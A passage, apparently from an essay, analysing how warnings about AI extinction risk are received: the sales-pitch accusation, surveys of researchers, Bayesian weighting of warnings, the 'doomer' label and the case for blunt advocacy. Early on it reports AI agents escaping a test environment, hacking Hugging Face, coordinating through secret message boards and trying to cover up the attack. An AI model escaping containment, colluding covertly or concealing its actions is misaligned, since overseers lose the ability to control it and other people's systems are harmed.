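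Seymour offers a philosophical objection. Warnings often describe an AI that acquires an unintended goal, hides it, and then pursues power to achieve it. He replies that a language model has no more inner goals than a thermostat does. In his view, researchers may describe a model's behaviour in terms of goals because that helps them predict it, but they are wrong to treat the description as a cause that can produce further goals.

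A system can do harm without having desires, just as a thermostat can burn a house down. Safety depends on whether the system reliably behaves as if it had a harmful goal, and there were examples of this by the time Seymour wrote. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their controlled environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Futrelle (2026) reports in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* that outside investigators found about 1,200 agents had coordinated the attack and tried to cover it up, using secret message boards they had built for themselves. Anthropic and Meta then disclosed five more break-ins by their own agents.

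Bender and colleagues recommend an article disputing that OpenAI's models "escaped containment". It is reasonable to blame the company instead of the software, but somebody else's systems were hacked either way. After that summer, it is no longer accurate to say there is no evidence of AI developers losing control of their systems.

Extinction is a far larger claim. The agents showed no superhuman intelligence, according to Futrelle, and they left tens of thousands of messages describing what they had done. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote that the incident felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover. That is an expert's impression, and nobody knows how to measure the remaining distance. The incidents support worries about controlling AI much better than they support a date or a figure such as 10%.

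### The 3% figure

Critics who think a few loud voices have distorted the debate can point to *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), which analysed a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers conducted in June and July 2024. Of the 3,718 who wrote an answer to "What one thing most worries you about AI?", 3.4% (about 126) named existential risk. The most common answers were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%).

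The other 97% may still think the risk is real, just as the almost 93% who did not name jobs may still expect AI to affect employment. Suppose 1,000 researchers all put the chance of extinction at 5% and are all certain that AI will spread misinformation. If each of them named misinformation, the survey would record 0% for existential risk, even though all of them took it seriously.

A survey can show how many researchers think the risk is real only if it asks them directly, as Katja Grace and others did in 2023 with 2,778 AI researchers. Between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. O'Donovan and colleagues criticise that survey for treating researchers as forecasters, and note that the organisation behind it focuses on existential risk. Those are fair reasons to distrust the exact probabilities. But the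 two surveys don't necessarily conflict, because a researcher can give extinction a 10% chance and still name misuse as the main worry.

The 3.4% also depends on how the team sorted the answers. It counted "alignment and control" separately, at 4.0%, along with "advanced AI" (2.0%), unspecified fears about safety (1.6%) and human disempowerment (1.0%). Adding these to existential risk gives 12.0%. That is a maximum, because one answer could fall into as many as three categories, and some of these answers probably had nothing to do with catastrophe. The response rate was low, at 7.6%, and the researchers answered two years before the Hugging Face attack.

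*Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* (Karanam) reports that the share of researchers naming existential risk was about the same in industry as in universities. If the fear were mainly commercial, one might expect more of it in industry. This is only weak evidence against the sales-pitch theory, because survey answers are a poor way to advertise and "industry" includes many firms that have never issued a catastrophe warning.

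### How well the replies work

Many people who warn about extinction have no AI product to sell. Ball himself mentions the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the physicist Stephen Hawking, and Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023 to speak more freely. Yudkowsky and Soares work at a nonprofit institute. They may all still gain book sales, donations or fame from their warnings, but raising money for an AI company cannot be their motive. Their independence doesn't make them right, and Ball would say they have helped build the story that the industry now exploits.

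The warnings are also older than the companies accused of inventing them. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, a year before OpenAI was founded and seven years before Anthropic was. But Seymour uses the same history to support the sales-pitch view, because fear of AI was part of the justification for founding OpenAI as a competitor to Google's DeepMind. The chronology shows that marketing departments didn't make up the danger, but not whether companies now profit from it.

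Some speakers gave up their jobs. Leike left OpenAI complaining that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and Sharma left Anthropic warning that "the world is in peril", as Fortune recalled. Days after Coxon's posts, two more researchers said they were leaving Anthropic and Google DeepMind for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. The sacrifice varies, though. Leike joined Anthropic within weeks, and an experienced AI researcher is unlikely to stay unemployed for long. Resigning is decent evidence of sincerity, but Seymour already grants that, and Serazio says the warnings help to sell AI whether or not anyone intends it.

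Frightened voters may demand regulation that costs the industry far more than the publicity is worth. The investor Gavin Baker complained in August 2026 that Amodei was turning the public against AI and feeding opposition to data centres. Amodei answered that the public's distrust had other causes. If Baker is right, the warnings are a poor sales pitch for AI. They could still benefit the company that issues them, because it gets the credit for being responsible while the whole industry shares the backlash. A company might also prefer moderate rules now to harsh ones after a disaster. The possibility of a backlash therefore makes warnings risky for business, but it doesn't show that a calculating company would keep quiet.

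### How far a suspect warning should move a listener

A listener who suspects a sales pitch can use Bayes' rule to decide how much weight to give it. Let *p* be the probability that the listener gave to the danger beforehand, *a* the probability that the speaker would warn if the danger were real, and *b* the probability that the speaker would warn if it were not. After hearing the warning, the listener should believe in the danger with probability

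*pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*).

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that the danger is real. An executive with shares to sell would issue a warning with probability 0.9 if the danger were real and 0.8 if it were not, so this warning should raise the listener's estimate to 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.72), or about 11%. A cautious scientist who dislikes publicity would warn with probability 0.6 if the danger were real and 0.1 if it were not, so this warning should raise the estimate from 10% to 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.09), or 40%.

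The scientist is less likely than the executive to speak up about a real danger, yet is much more informative, because only the ratio of *a* to *b* matters:

| Speaker | Warns if danger is real (*a*) | Warns if it is not (*b*) | Ratio *a*/*b* | Listener's belief, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious scientist | 0.6 | 0.1 | 6 | 40% |
| Executive with shares to sell | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.125 | 11% |
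| Someone who warns regardless | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 | 10% |
| Someone likelier to warn about a false danger | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 5% |

Speakers who give up a valuable job should be more persuasive, because few people would do that over a danger they thought unreal, so *b* is lower. Adding more speakers helps less if they are colleagues who share an employer and read the same forums, because their judgements are not independent. If they were, ten executives with a ratio of 1.125 each would together raise the listener's estimate from 10% to 27%.

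Suspicion about the speaker's motive can make a warning worthless as evidence, as in the third row, and the listener's belief in the danger should then stay at 10%. It should fall below 10% only if the listener thinks the warning is more likely when the danger is unreal than when it is real, and a motive to exaggerate does not by itself imply that.

Newport suggests one possible reason in an earlier essay, *Dear AI Companies*. He imagines Ford announcing that its trucks might burst into flames and that it will keep making them anyway. He argues that companies that truly believed their own warnings would stop building AI. A listener who agrees may take a warning as a sign that the company has seen nothing alarming, since a company that had would stop, or at least keep quiet. A reader replying to Newport noted that oil companies did keep quiet about the harm their products caused. But the listener's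 inference overlooks people who believe in the danger and also believe that a worse company would take their place if they stopped, as Amodei has long argued.

Missing evidence could also lower belief. Suppose the listener thinks an insider who warns of a danger would have documents to show half the time if the danger is real, but only 5% of the time if it isn't. If the executive from the example warns without producing any, *a* falls to 0.45 and *b* to 0.76, and the listener's belief drops from 10% to about 6%. This boomerang effect occurs even though the listener is calm, and the executive could have avoided it by publishing the documents.

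## How "doomer" is used to dismiss warnings

"Doomer" is a usually dismissive label for someone who thinks an AI catastrophe is likely, though some of the first people it described chose it for themselves. Calling someone a doomer takes less effort than accusing them of making a sales pitch, because the critic doesn't have to say what they are selling. By September 2026, the word's users included conservative columnists and left-wing critics of the AI industry, two groups that otherwise agree on little.

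### From oil forums to AI

In the mid-2000s, people on internet forums argued about "peak oil", the point at which world oil production would begin a permanent decline. Some expected industrial civilisation to collapse and billions to die, and called themselves doomers. Peak Oil Debunked's *Confessions of an Ex-Doomer* (2006) is a first-hand account by a writer who signed as Doctor Doom. After finding a website called Life After the Oil Crash, Doctor Doom fell into "a black despair" and took the label, then read about wind, solar and biofuels and began to find flaws in the argument. For instance, the website rejected each alternative because it couldn't replace oil by itself, although several together might. Doctor Doom came to see doomerism as dogma. Doomers called anyone who doubted the collapse an optimist, but the writer preferred "realist".

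People who worried about oil also used the word to set themselves apart from those who worried more. *Meet The Doomers* (Bull, 2009) told readers of a Canadian website that if they thought the site's own articles on peak oil were nuts, they should look at the doomers. In *Collapsitarians Unite and Fall Down Together* (2010), a discussion on the website MetaFilter, a commenter called a news story about self-described doomers a "deeply unfair, smarmy characterization".

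The word then acquired a second meaning. According to Know Your Meme, an anonymous 4chan user posted a cartoon character called the Doomer on 16 September 2018, a depressed, alcoholic 23-year-old with no hope of a career. This meaning described a mood rather than a theory about energy like the one the peak-oil doomers held. Anyone who calls an AI researcher a doomer now can draw on both meanings.

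In May 2022 a Twitter user calling himself Beff Jezos announced a movement named "effective accelerationism", or e/acc, in a post quoted in The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*. Forbes later identified him as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked at Google. The movement's followers want AI to advance as fast as possible, and trust competition more than governments to deal with any dangers. Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation* describes them dismissing people who warned of those dangers as "doomers" or "decels", short for decelerationists. Studio Dirt listed AI doomers and decels alongside "safetycels", which borrows its ending from "incel".

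### Andreessen's manifesto

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, brought similar ideas to a wider audience. His June 2023 essay, "Why AI Will Save the World", described the AI risk movement as a cult. *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’ is both political and utopian, despite his denials* (Meyer, 2023) called that essay a "screed". *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023), published on 16 October, went further and put Beff Jezos first on a list of "patron saints".

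The manifesto never uses the word "doomer", but it dismisses warnings in the same way, at greater length. Andreessen lists "existential risk" first among the names of a "mass demoralization campaign" that he thinks has lasted six decades. He says his enemies are bad ideas and not bad people, but then describes the people who hold those ideas as "suffering from ressentiment", which he explains as a mixture of resentment, bitterness and rage. He promises to show them that their fears are unwarranted, but doesn't discuss how anyone would control a system more capable than its makers. His substantive argument is that if AI is slowed down, people will die whom it could have saved. That harm is real, and someone who thinks extinction fairly likely would still have to weigh it.

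Andreessen opens the manifesto by writing that "we are told" to be angry, pessimistic and miserable about technology. Warnings about AI are mostly claims about what might happen, and few include instructions about how to feel. But a reader who accepts Andreessen's version will take each warning as an order, and even a mild one may provoke reactance by seeming to threaten their freedom to make up their own mind.

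### The word in American politics

In August 2025, two months before he accused Anthropic of fear-mongering, David Sacks wrote on X that the "Doomer narratives were wrong". He argued that doomers had predicted one AI model would improve itself and leave the others far behind, but that the leading models were performing about equally well. That is a fair objection to one scenario, though several companies could still lose control of similar systems at about the same time.

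Writers sometimes use "doomer" without dismissing the warnings. The subheading of The Atlantic's *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* (2025), published the same month, described the industry's apocalyptic voices as "harder to dismiss".

Coxon's posts prompted harsher uses of "doomer". Eight days after them, David Strom published two columns on the conservative website Hot Air. In *The AI Doom Is Y2K, Climate Change, and COVID*, Strom (2026) suggested that somebody had planned the panic and staged the incidents that set it off, while admitting there was "no direct proof". His circumstantial evidence included a Wall Street Journal story that was ready before Coxon posted, and bills that Democrats had already written. Neither is unusual, since people who resign in protest often brief a newspaper first, and legislators who had been worried for months would have had bills ready.

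In *Just Because the AI Doomerism Is Overhyped* (2026), Strom wrote that Democrats had joined the "Doomer bandwagon" to control what AI presents as reality. He called the method "the COVID playbook", in which frightened people accept things they would normally refuse. Many Americans did lose freedoms during the pandemic, when officials closed schools and businesses and some employers required vaccination. Brehm predicted more reactance to a threat that implies further demands. Coxon asked his readers for almost nothing, but a reader who has Covid in mind can imagine the demands that might follow.

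In the same column, Strom warns of cyberattacks, fraud, economic disruption and the use of AI to make dangerous viruses faster and more cheaply. He would presumably tell a pollster that AI could do serious harm. He rejects the story of a machine that turns on humanity, the people who tell it and the regulation they want. His columns are therefore poor evidence of a boomerang effect on beliefs about AI's dangers, and they fit solution aversion better.

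Others made similar comparisons with less suspicion. Lind (2026), in *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic*, argued in the online magazine UnHerd that existing laws, with some changes, can deal with AI, because AI is a tool with different uses in medicine, commerce and defence. That argument does not depend on the word "panic". The Dossier's *The Same Prophets Who Sold You Climate Doom Are Now Selling You* answers fears about employment with Anthropic's own research, which found no systematic rise in unemployment among the most exposed workers since late 2022. This finding is relevant to forecasts of mass unemployment but provides almost no evidence about extinction, which "AI doom" can also mean.

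On the left, Bender and Hanna's podcast, Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, devoted a May 2026 episode to Senator Sanders's panel on the existential threat of AI. The hosts were frustrated that he mentioned labour and data centres but concentrated on "the doomerism". Their guest, Nathalie Maréchal, said he had somehow become convinced "that the doomers were right". In their newsletter, Bender and colleagues call the podcast's approach to such ideas "ridicule as praxis", so the mockery is deliberate. They also offer a long reading list, where curious listeners can look for the argument.

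### What the label does to a claim

A critic can try to refute Hubinger's claim that AI has a more than 10% chance of killing everyone within a decade, perhaps by showing that the number is too high. Calling him a doomer instead describes his character. It implies that he would be gloomy whatever the evidence, in which case his warning carries no information.

We can partly check whether someone would warn about AI regardless of the evidence by looking at their record. Yudkowsky, the most famous doomer, co-founded his institute in 2000 to speed up the creation of superintelligent AI, and changed course after concluding that it might be deadly. He may be wrong about the danger, but a gloomy temperament is a poor explanation of how he came to believe in it.

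The label also groups together people who disagree a great deal. Consider three people who put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1%, 10% and 95%. Most users of the word would call the last two doomers and the first a sceptic. Odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, give a better measure of how much evidence separates them:

| Estimate | Odds | Ratio to the odds at 10% |
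|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 to 99 | 11 times lower |
| 10% | 1 to 9 | 1 |
| 95% | 19 to 1 | 171 times higher |

Evidence that multiplied the odds of the danger by 11 would bring the sceptic up to Hubinger's estimate of 10%. Moving someone from 10% to 95% would take evidence more than 15 times as strong. By this measure, a doomer at 10% is much closer to the sceptic than to a doomer at 95%.

People called doomers disagree about policy as well as about the odds of extinction. Yudkowsky wants a halt, while Amodei runs an AI company. This weakens the possible defense that their different estimates hardly matter for policy because even a 10% chance of extinction justifies drastic action.

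The label can also mark the speaker as an outsider. Later in his second column, Strom associates the people around the AI industry with polycules (networks of people in overlapping romantic relationships), "bizarre ethical formulas" and the convicted fraudster Sam Bankman-Fried. He says too many of the industry's preferred regulators are "a bunch of crazies with a financial interest". The financial interest is a fair reason for doubt, since it could affect what they say. Mentioning the romantic arrangements is source derogation, because they have no bearing on whether AI is dangerous but may make a reader reluctant to be seen agreeing.

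### The case for the word

People who use the word "doomer" can say that it describes a real position. In *The AI Apocalypse*, an essay for the Social Science Research Council, Thelot uses "doomers" simply as the counterpart of "optimists", for people who expect smarter-than-human AI to turn out badly. A short name is also useful because "people who think AI catastrophe is likely" is too long to keep repeating.

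People who dismiss warnings as "doomer" can also point to a recognisable outlook, with its own vocabulary and favourite scenarios. Hemenway argued that peak oil forecasts of collapse followed the Western myth of the apocalypse so closely that the myth must have played a part. "Doctor Doom" noted that the people making such forecasts mostly cited each other. Both observations could apply to AI, and the second is a good reason not to treat the judgements of those giving warnings as independent. Resemblance to a myth is weaker evidence, because real dangers can resemble myths too. Nuclear war, for example, would bring fire from the sky and the end of civilisation.

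Predictions of doom also have a bad record. *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, an essay from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, compares the fear of AI to earlier scares, such as famine, overpopulation and peak oil, none of which came true. Doctor Doom's story supports this more strongly than its writer intended, because the self-described realist also thought oil production was at or near its peak in 2006, and it has since reached new records.

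One of the CSIS examples is weaker. A pundit said in 2019 that the next pandemic would kill tens of millions in a short time, and the essay counts this as a failure because Covid-19 killed 7 million in three years. But 7 million is roughly the number of deaths countries officially reported. The World Health Organization estimated about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021 alone, so the forecast looks exaggerated but hardly foolish. The Y2K computer bug, which Strom includes in his headline, is also ambiguous. Little went wrong on 1 January 2000, but programmers had spent years repairing software. Countries that did less also had few problems, so people still dispute how much the repairs prevented.

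A record of failure should lower a listener's estimate, though perhaps by less than it seems. A simple formula for such cases is Laplace's rule of succession. If *n* predictions of a certain kind have all failed, the rule gives the next one a probability of

1 / (*n* + 2).

After eight failed panics, the rule gives a probability of 1 in 10, the same figure Hubinger gave as a minimum. Getting down to 1% would take 98 failures. The rule is crude because it starts by treating every probability as equally likely, which favors the forecasters, and assumes that peak oil and AI are predictions of the same kind. It also can't count an extinction forecast that came true, because nobody would be left to record it. The track record is a reason to start with a lower estimate, but the listener still has to look at the evidence about AI.

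### How the people it describes respond

Some people who warn about AI reject the label. Amodei told the newsletter Big Technology in July 2025 that he got very angry when people called him a doomer. His father had died of an illness that became far more treatable a few years later, and Amodei said he understood the benefits of AI as well as anyone.

In January 2026 Amodei used the word against others. His essay *The Adolescence of Technology* urges readers to avoid "doomerism", by which he means treating the danger in a quasi-religious way as well as believing that doom is inevitable. He thinks sensational voices in 2023 and 2024 made a backlash inevitable by using off-putting language and demanding extreme measures without enough evidence. This is his impression, and a backlash among politicians could also have come from lobbying or from the usual polarisation of a new issue. Much like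 Bull in 2009, he used the word to show that a worried person can be reasonable. This may help his credibility, but it also reinforces the view that being a "doomer" is bad.

Others adopt the name. The commentator Liron Shapira, for example, hosts a podcast called *Doom Debates*. Using the word cheerfully makes it less effective as an insult, though listeners who know only the depressed cartoon character may not get the joke. Some worried writers use another name, such as "AI notkilleveryoneism", for the effort to stop AI from killing everyone. It describes the aim more precisely than "AI safety" does, but it is awkward to say and probably won't change the mind of anyone who finds the speakers odd.

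### Experiments on comparable labels

Research on activists suggests that an unappealing messenger can weaken a message. In *The Ironic Impact of Activists*, Bashir, Lockwood and colleagues (2013) asked 228 Americans to describe typical feminists and environmentalists. The answers were overwhelmingly negative, and common descriptions of environmentalists included "tree-hugger" and "hippie."

In another of their experiments, 140 Americans read an article about climate change that urged them to live more sustainably. Some were told that the author was a stereotypical activist who held rallies outside chemical research laboratories. Others were told that he organised social events to raise money for environmental groups, and a third group learned nothing about his activism. People who read the stereotypical activist's article were less motivated to change their behaviour than the other two groups.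 Since everyone read the article, the result shows reduced persuasion but can't show a boomerang. Each group had only about 47 people. The experiment measured willingness to act, so belief in climate change may not have changed.

Labels attached to claims seem to have less effect. Wood (2016), in *Some Dare Call It Conspiracy*, gave 150 people a list of historical and speculative theories. They judged the theories no less likely when these were labeled "conspiracy theories" than when they were labeled "ideas". In a second experiment, 802 people read a news article about invented political corruption. Those who saw "conspiracy theories" believed the accusations about as much as those who saw "corruption allegations". If Wood divided the 802 evenly between two versions, the 95% margin of error was about 0.14 standard deviations, or 0.2 points on a seven-point scale with a standard deviation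 of 1.5. A large effect is therefore unlikely, but the experiment could have missed a small one.

Wood had expected the label to make claims less believable, and suggested that films and television may have made conspiracy theories seem romantic. "Doomer" could gain a similar appeal if people associate it with whistleblowers who gave up good jobs. Douglas, van Prooijen and Sutton (2022) found that people tend to call a claim a conspiracy theory because they already disbelieve it. Many people who say "doomer" may likewise have rejected the warning before using the word.

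Neither line of research matches "doomer" exactly. Wood varied a word, but applied it to a claim. Bashir and colleagues varied the messenger, but did so by describing what he did. To measure the effect of "doomer" itself, a researcher could take one short warning that puts the chance of extinction at 10% and randomly assign people to four groups:

- **No warning:** they answer the questions without reading anything.
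- **Neutral name:** they read the warning from "an AI researcher".
- **Label:** they read the same warning from "an AI doomer".
- **Neutral name with disagreement:** they read it from "an AI researcher", with a note that other experts disagree.

The last group is necessary because "doomer" also implies that somebody finds the speaker unconvincing, and knowing that alone could lower belief. If the label itself matters, people who see the speaker called a "doomer" should be less concerned than those who read the note. The effect would be a boomerang only if concern in the "doomer" group fell below concern in the group that read nothing. Each group would need about 880 people, or roughly 3,500 in all, to give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 points on the seven-point scale.

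The researcher should also ask readers what probability of extinction they think the speaker gave, since the label may lead them to remember 10% as near certainty. Finally, the researcher could ask readers for a private estimate of the danger and then invite them all to sign a public petition. If the label only makes agreement embarrassing, it should reduce the number of signatures without changing the private estimates.

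## The view that danger should be stated plainly

Some of the people critics most often call doomers think the best response is to speak more bluntly. Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author and president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued for this in MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025). He thinks people who fear superintelligence, especially those who work in policy, are "far too cowardly" about saying so.

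His institute had already adopted this policy. MIRI's (2024) communications strategy aims to persuade the major powers to shut down development of the most advanced AI. Advisers had told the staff to be more diplomatic and save their credibility. The staff replied that plenty of organisations already offer a watered-down message, that audiences "know when they're being manipulated", and that only the full message will motivate the drastic measures they want. They accept that some policymakers may stop inviting them.

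Some of these arguments are about honesty and others are about what works. Experiments can only test the second kind.

### Whether understating a danger is dishonest

Connor Leahy, who then ran the AI company Conjecture, and a co-author called Gabe made the strictest version of the honesty argument. They complained that many people in AI safety privately want AI development to stop but publicly support something milder because they fear politicians will ignore them. Leahy and Gabe call this lying, which they define to include "hiding your beliefs, in ways that predictably leads people to believe false things". They would be honest even if it raised the chance of catastrophe, so no evidence of a backfire could change their minds.

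A reader replied that most people wouldn't call this a lie. Someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour can honestly campaign for $15 because it is more achievable, as long as they don't misrepresent what they would prefer. The reply seems right, and it suggests a test of honesty based on whether listeners come away with a false idea of what the speaker believes. Trippenbach and colleagues want campaigners to start with jobs and children, but they pass this test in their own writing because they say openly that they fear extinction. A campaigner following their plan would fail it by telling a parent that chatbot romances were the worst thing about AI while privately expecting extinction.

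Honesty also rules out exaggeration. In the comments on *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, one reader rejected the claim that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence, but still liked Soares's advice. The reader suggested finding a position you do hold and stating it without embarrassment, perhaps that the threat is real and society should do more about it. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% would mislead people by sounding as nearly certain as Yudkowsky.

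### What hedging tells a listener

Soares also thinks hedging makes listeners suspicious. His main example is SB 1047, a California bill that would, roughly, have required AI companies to file annual safety reports. He had advised its drafters, some of them his friends, to say outright that AI threatens extinction and to ask for much stronger rules. The legislature weakened the bill and passed it, and the governor vetoed it in 2024.

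Around this time, Senator Cruz said that regulation would put America behind China, and JD Vance said that it would entrench the big technology companies. Soares concluded that politicians saw the bill as regulatory capture. He reasoned that asking for annual reports would look "fishy" if the bill's supporters really expected everyone to die.

The inference is sound if listeners have the right expectations. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that a sincere believer in extinction would propose annual reports, and a 30% chance that a company seeking an advantage would. If the listener first thought the two were equally likely to be behind the bill, the proposal should lower their estimate that the backer is sincere from 50% to 25%.

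But Soares's friend drew the opposite lesson from the veto, that a slightly milder bill might have survived. Soares concedes that the episode fits both views. Cruz and Vance were objecting to regulation, so they might have objected even more to a bill with stronger rules. Cruz did call the risk "scary as hell" after Coxon's blunt posts, but AI agents had hacked Hugging Face that summer, and the hack may have changed his tone more than the bluntness did.

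Hedging seems to do little harm when it means admitting uncertainty rather than avoiding the subject. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues (2020) ran five experiments with 5,780 people on how stating uncertainty affects trust in numbers. People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and the source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was put into words instead of a numerical range. A speaker who thinks the chance of extinction is between 5% and 20% can probably say so without losing much trust.

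Even campaigners who want the danger stated plainly value this kind of hedging. Leticia García Martínez briefs British politicians for ControlAI, a nonprofit that wants to prevent the development of superintelligence. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, she writes that confidence is "cheap and often suspect" in Parliament because so many people there are trying to influence somebody. She recommends saying how certain you are and admitting when a question is outside your expertise.

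### Guesses about what people will accept

Soares suspects that people who fear a backlash are mistaking their own discomfort for their audience's reaction. He describes a dinner where he urged the other guests to speak their minds to an elected official. The boldest suggestion was that future AI might help Iranians work out how to make nuclear material. The official replied that they were more worried about superintelligence wiping out humanity, in a process that could begin within three years.

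He also cites advance praise for his book. He and Yudkowsky approached about seven national security professionals, of whom five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. But most of the elected officials and AI workers they approached declined to comment, and some officials praised the book only in private. Sceptics seldom write endorsements, so the praise is poor evidence of how a sceptical reader would react.

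ControlAI's experience is better evidence because it contradicted a prediction. The group asked British parliamentarians to sign a statement whose first sentence mentions "the risk of extinction from AI". When García Martínez and her colleagues showed it to some staffers and MPs, they all said nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, by lgonza and a co-author, reports that 125 parliamentarians had signed by 5 May 2026. About 48.5% of the politicians who were not already supporters signed after a briefing.

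Both writers belong to a group that works with ControlAI, and they declare the conflict of interest. They compare the campaign with eight others, including Zero Hour, which gained the support of 246 parliamentarians for a climate bill in about five and a half years. ControlAI was faster, at 94 a year to Zero Hour's 45 or so, but the two campaigns differed in much more than bluntness.

The 125 signatories are about 7% of the members of Britain's national and devolved legislatures, and members who agree to a meeting are probably more receptive than the rest. Andrea Miotti writes in *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (2026) that the group informs lawmakers "without mincing words". We don't know whether a softer briefing would have won more signatures or fewer. To find out, ControlAI would have to choose at random which politicians received one.

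### Whether strong demands make moderate ones look reasonable

Campaigners for a pause in AI development often add that extreme positions help moderate ones. *Explaining the Joke*, a post in favour of a pause, says that fringe groups give moderates more room to work by widening the range of ideas people will discuss. Researchers call this a positive radical flank effect. A negative one occurs when radicals make the whole movement look unreasonable.

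PauseAI, an international campaign group, partly agrees. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, Da Rui and Fournes count radical activists among the groups a movement needs. But they want PauseAI's own protests to look mainstream, and they refuse to work with anyone they expect to foster violence.

Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, tested the idea in two online experiments with 2,772 people. In the first, participants read about two animal rights groups, one of which was always moderate. The researchers varied the other group's demands and tactics. It wanted either better conditions on farms or an end to all use of animals, and its activists either held peaceful marches or, in the radical version, blocked traffic, threw blood over meat lorries and in some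 cases advocated violence. Everyone read about this group before the one that was always moderate.

Average support for each group changed as follows:

| Change in the first group | Support for the first group | Support for the moderate group |
|---|---|---|
| Radical tactics instead of moderate ones | 3.94 → 2.99 | 5.01 → 5.25 |
| Radical demands instead of moderate ones | 4.46 → 2.53 | 5.11 → 5.15 |

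Radical tactics slightly increased support for the moderates, by about 0.14 standard deviations. Radical demands had almost no effect on support for the moderates and greatly reduced support for the radicals. The second experiment, on climate change, had a similar result. Support for the moderate group rose from 69 to 73 when the radical group damaged property and threw stones at cars, but hardly changed when the radical group demanded an end to fossil fuels within a year instead of a gradual phase-out.

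This weakens the argument as it applies to AI, because MIRI makes a radical demand by peaceful means, the combination that failed to help the moderates. But the experiments lasted only minutes, whereas campaigners hope to change what politicians consider normal over several years. Simpson and colleagues also point out that reading about the two groups in quick succession may have exaggerated the contrast between them.

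*The activist's dilemma* (2020), by Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff, reports six experiments on extreme protest tactics, defined as those that disrupt or harm other people, such as blocking highways or vandalising property. Participants supported movements less when protesters used these tactics. Feinberg said in *Extreme action costs popular support for protest movements, new study finds* (2020) that extreme protests against Donald Trump even made people more willing to support him.

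A later study, *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement*, included a control group. People who read about extreme protests became less willing to join the climate movement and less supportive of policies such as a carbon tax, and the drop was larger for more extreme protests. This is a boomerang effect on policy opinions. The researchers found no benefit to a more moderate group. A 2025 review by Chamberlain and Madsen, summarised in Climate Matters' *Study of the month*, found that radicals can help or harm moderates, and that harm is more likely when the radicals use violence.

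The radical flank argument also conflicts with the argument from honesty. Someone who demands a worldwide halt only to make safety audits look modest is misleading people about what they want. MIRI avoids this problem because it does want the halt, but then any benefit to moderates is a side effect and can't be the reason for the demand.

### Grave content and controlling wording

Candour limits what a speaker can claim, but leaves a lot of freedom over how to address the listener. Seriousness and pressure can combine in four ways:

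| | Leaves the reader free | Pressures the reader |
|---|---|---|
| **Mild claim** | "I think AI will make some jobs harder to find." | "You have to accept that AI will cost jobs." |
| **Grave claim** | "I think AI could kill everyone, and I want companies to stop building it." | "AI could kill everyone, and you have no excuse for doubting it." |

A person who believes the grave claim would mislead people by making only the mild one. But honesty does not require anything in the right-hand column, which is where Brehm's theory predicts reactance.

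Soares accepts much of this. In a footnote he explains that by cowardice he means a message's content, not its tone, and that apparent arrogance can cause a backlash. In the comments he gave examples of sentences he considered courageous, including "On my model, this is your most likely cause of death." He contrasted these with evasions, such as saying "we can all agree" that it would be bad if AI helped terrorists make biological weapons. A reader noticed that the courageous sentences mostly described what the speaker thought, which left the listener free to disagree, while the evasive ones assumed agreement. If so, a blunt warning that states the speaker's own view can be less controlling than a diplomatic one.

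His advice is less consistent elsewhere. He suggests asking a dismissive listener what they think they know that Nobel laureates and the heads of AI laboratories don't. The question points to real evidence about expert opinion, but it could also make the listener feel stupid for doubting. A listener who feels pushed can regain their sense of freedom by deciding that the experts are biased.

Soares also advises treating the danger as obvious. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, objected in the discussion of *A case for courage*. He argued that if a speaker treats a contested claim as obvious, listeners may wonder whether the speaker takes them for idiots, and may not feel able to ask why they should believe it. He recommended stating concerns plainly while making clear which parts people may not find obvious. Soares replied that nobody should pretend to find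 something obvious or condescend to people who don't find it obvious.

MIRI's staff think that only a worldwide shutdown will prevent disaster, so an honest account of their view has to include some freedom-threatening language. They can still present the view as their own conclusion and give their reasons. Experiments on forceful language have tested other ways to soften it.

ControlAI's statement is a good example of a grave warning that puts little pressure on the reader. It attributes the warning about extinction to Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and company executives, then says Britain can secure AI's benefits by keeping a promise to regulate the most powerful systems. A politician can sign it without giving a personal estimate of the danger. ControlAI's success therefore suggests that politicians will tolerate the word "extinction", but it is little evidence of how they would respond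 to "you must ban this now".

### How often information reverses opinion

The fear that a blunt warning will reverse opinion comes partly from a well-known 2010 experiment by Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler. They found that conservatives who read a correction stating that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction became more likely to believe that it had them. Writers cited the result for years as proof that facts can backfire.

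Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter looked for more cases of backfire in *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2019). They tested 52 issues in five experiments with more than 10,100 people, choosing politically divisive issues where a backfire seemed most likely. Participants read a misleading claim by a politician, and some, chosen at random, then read a correction. Everyone then said how far they agreed with the claim. No correction backfired. On average, people moved towards the facts even when the facts were awkward for their own side.

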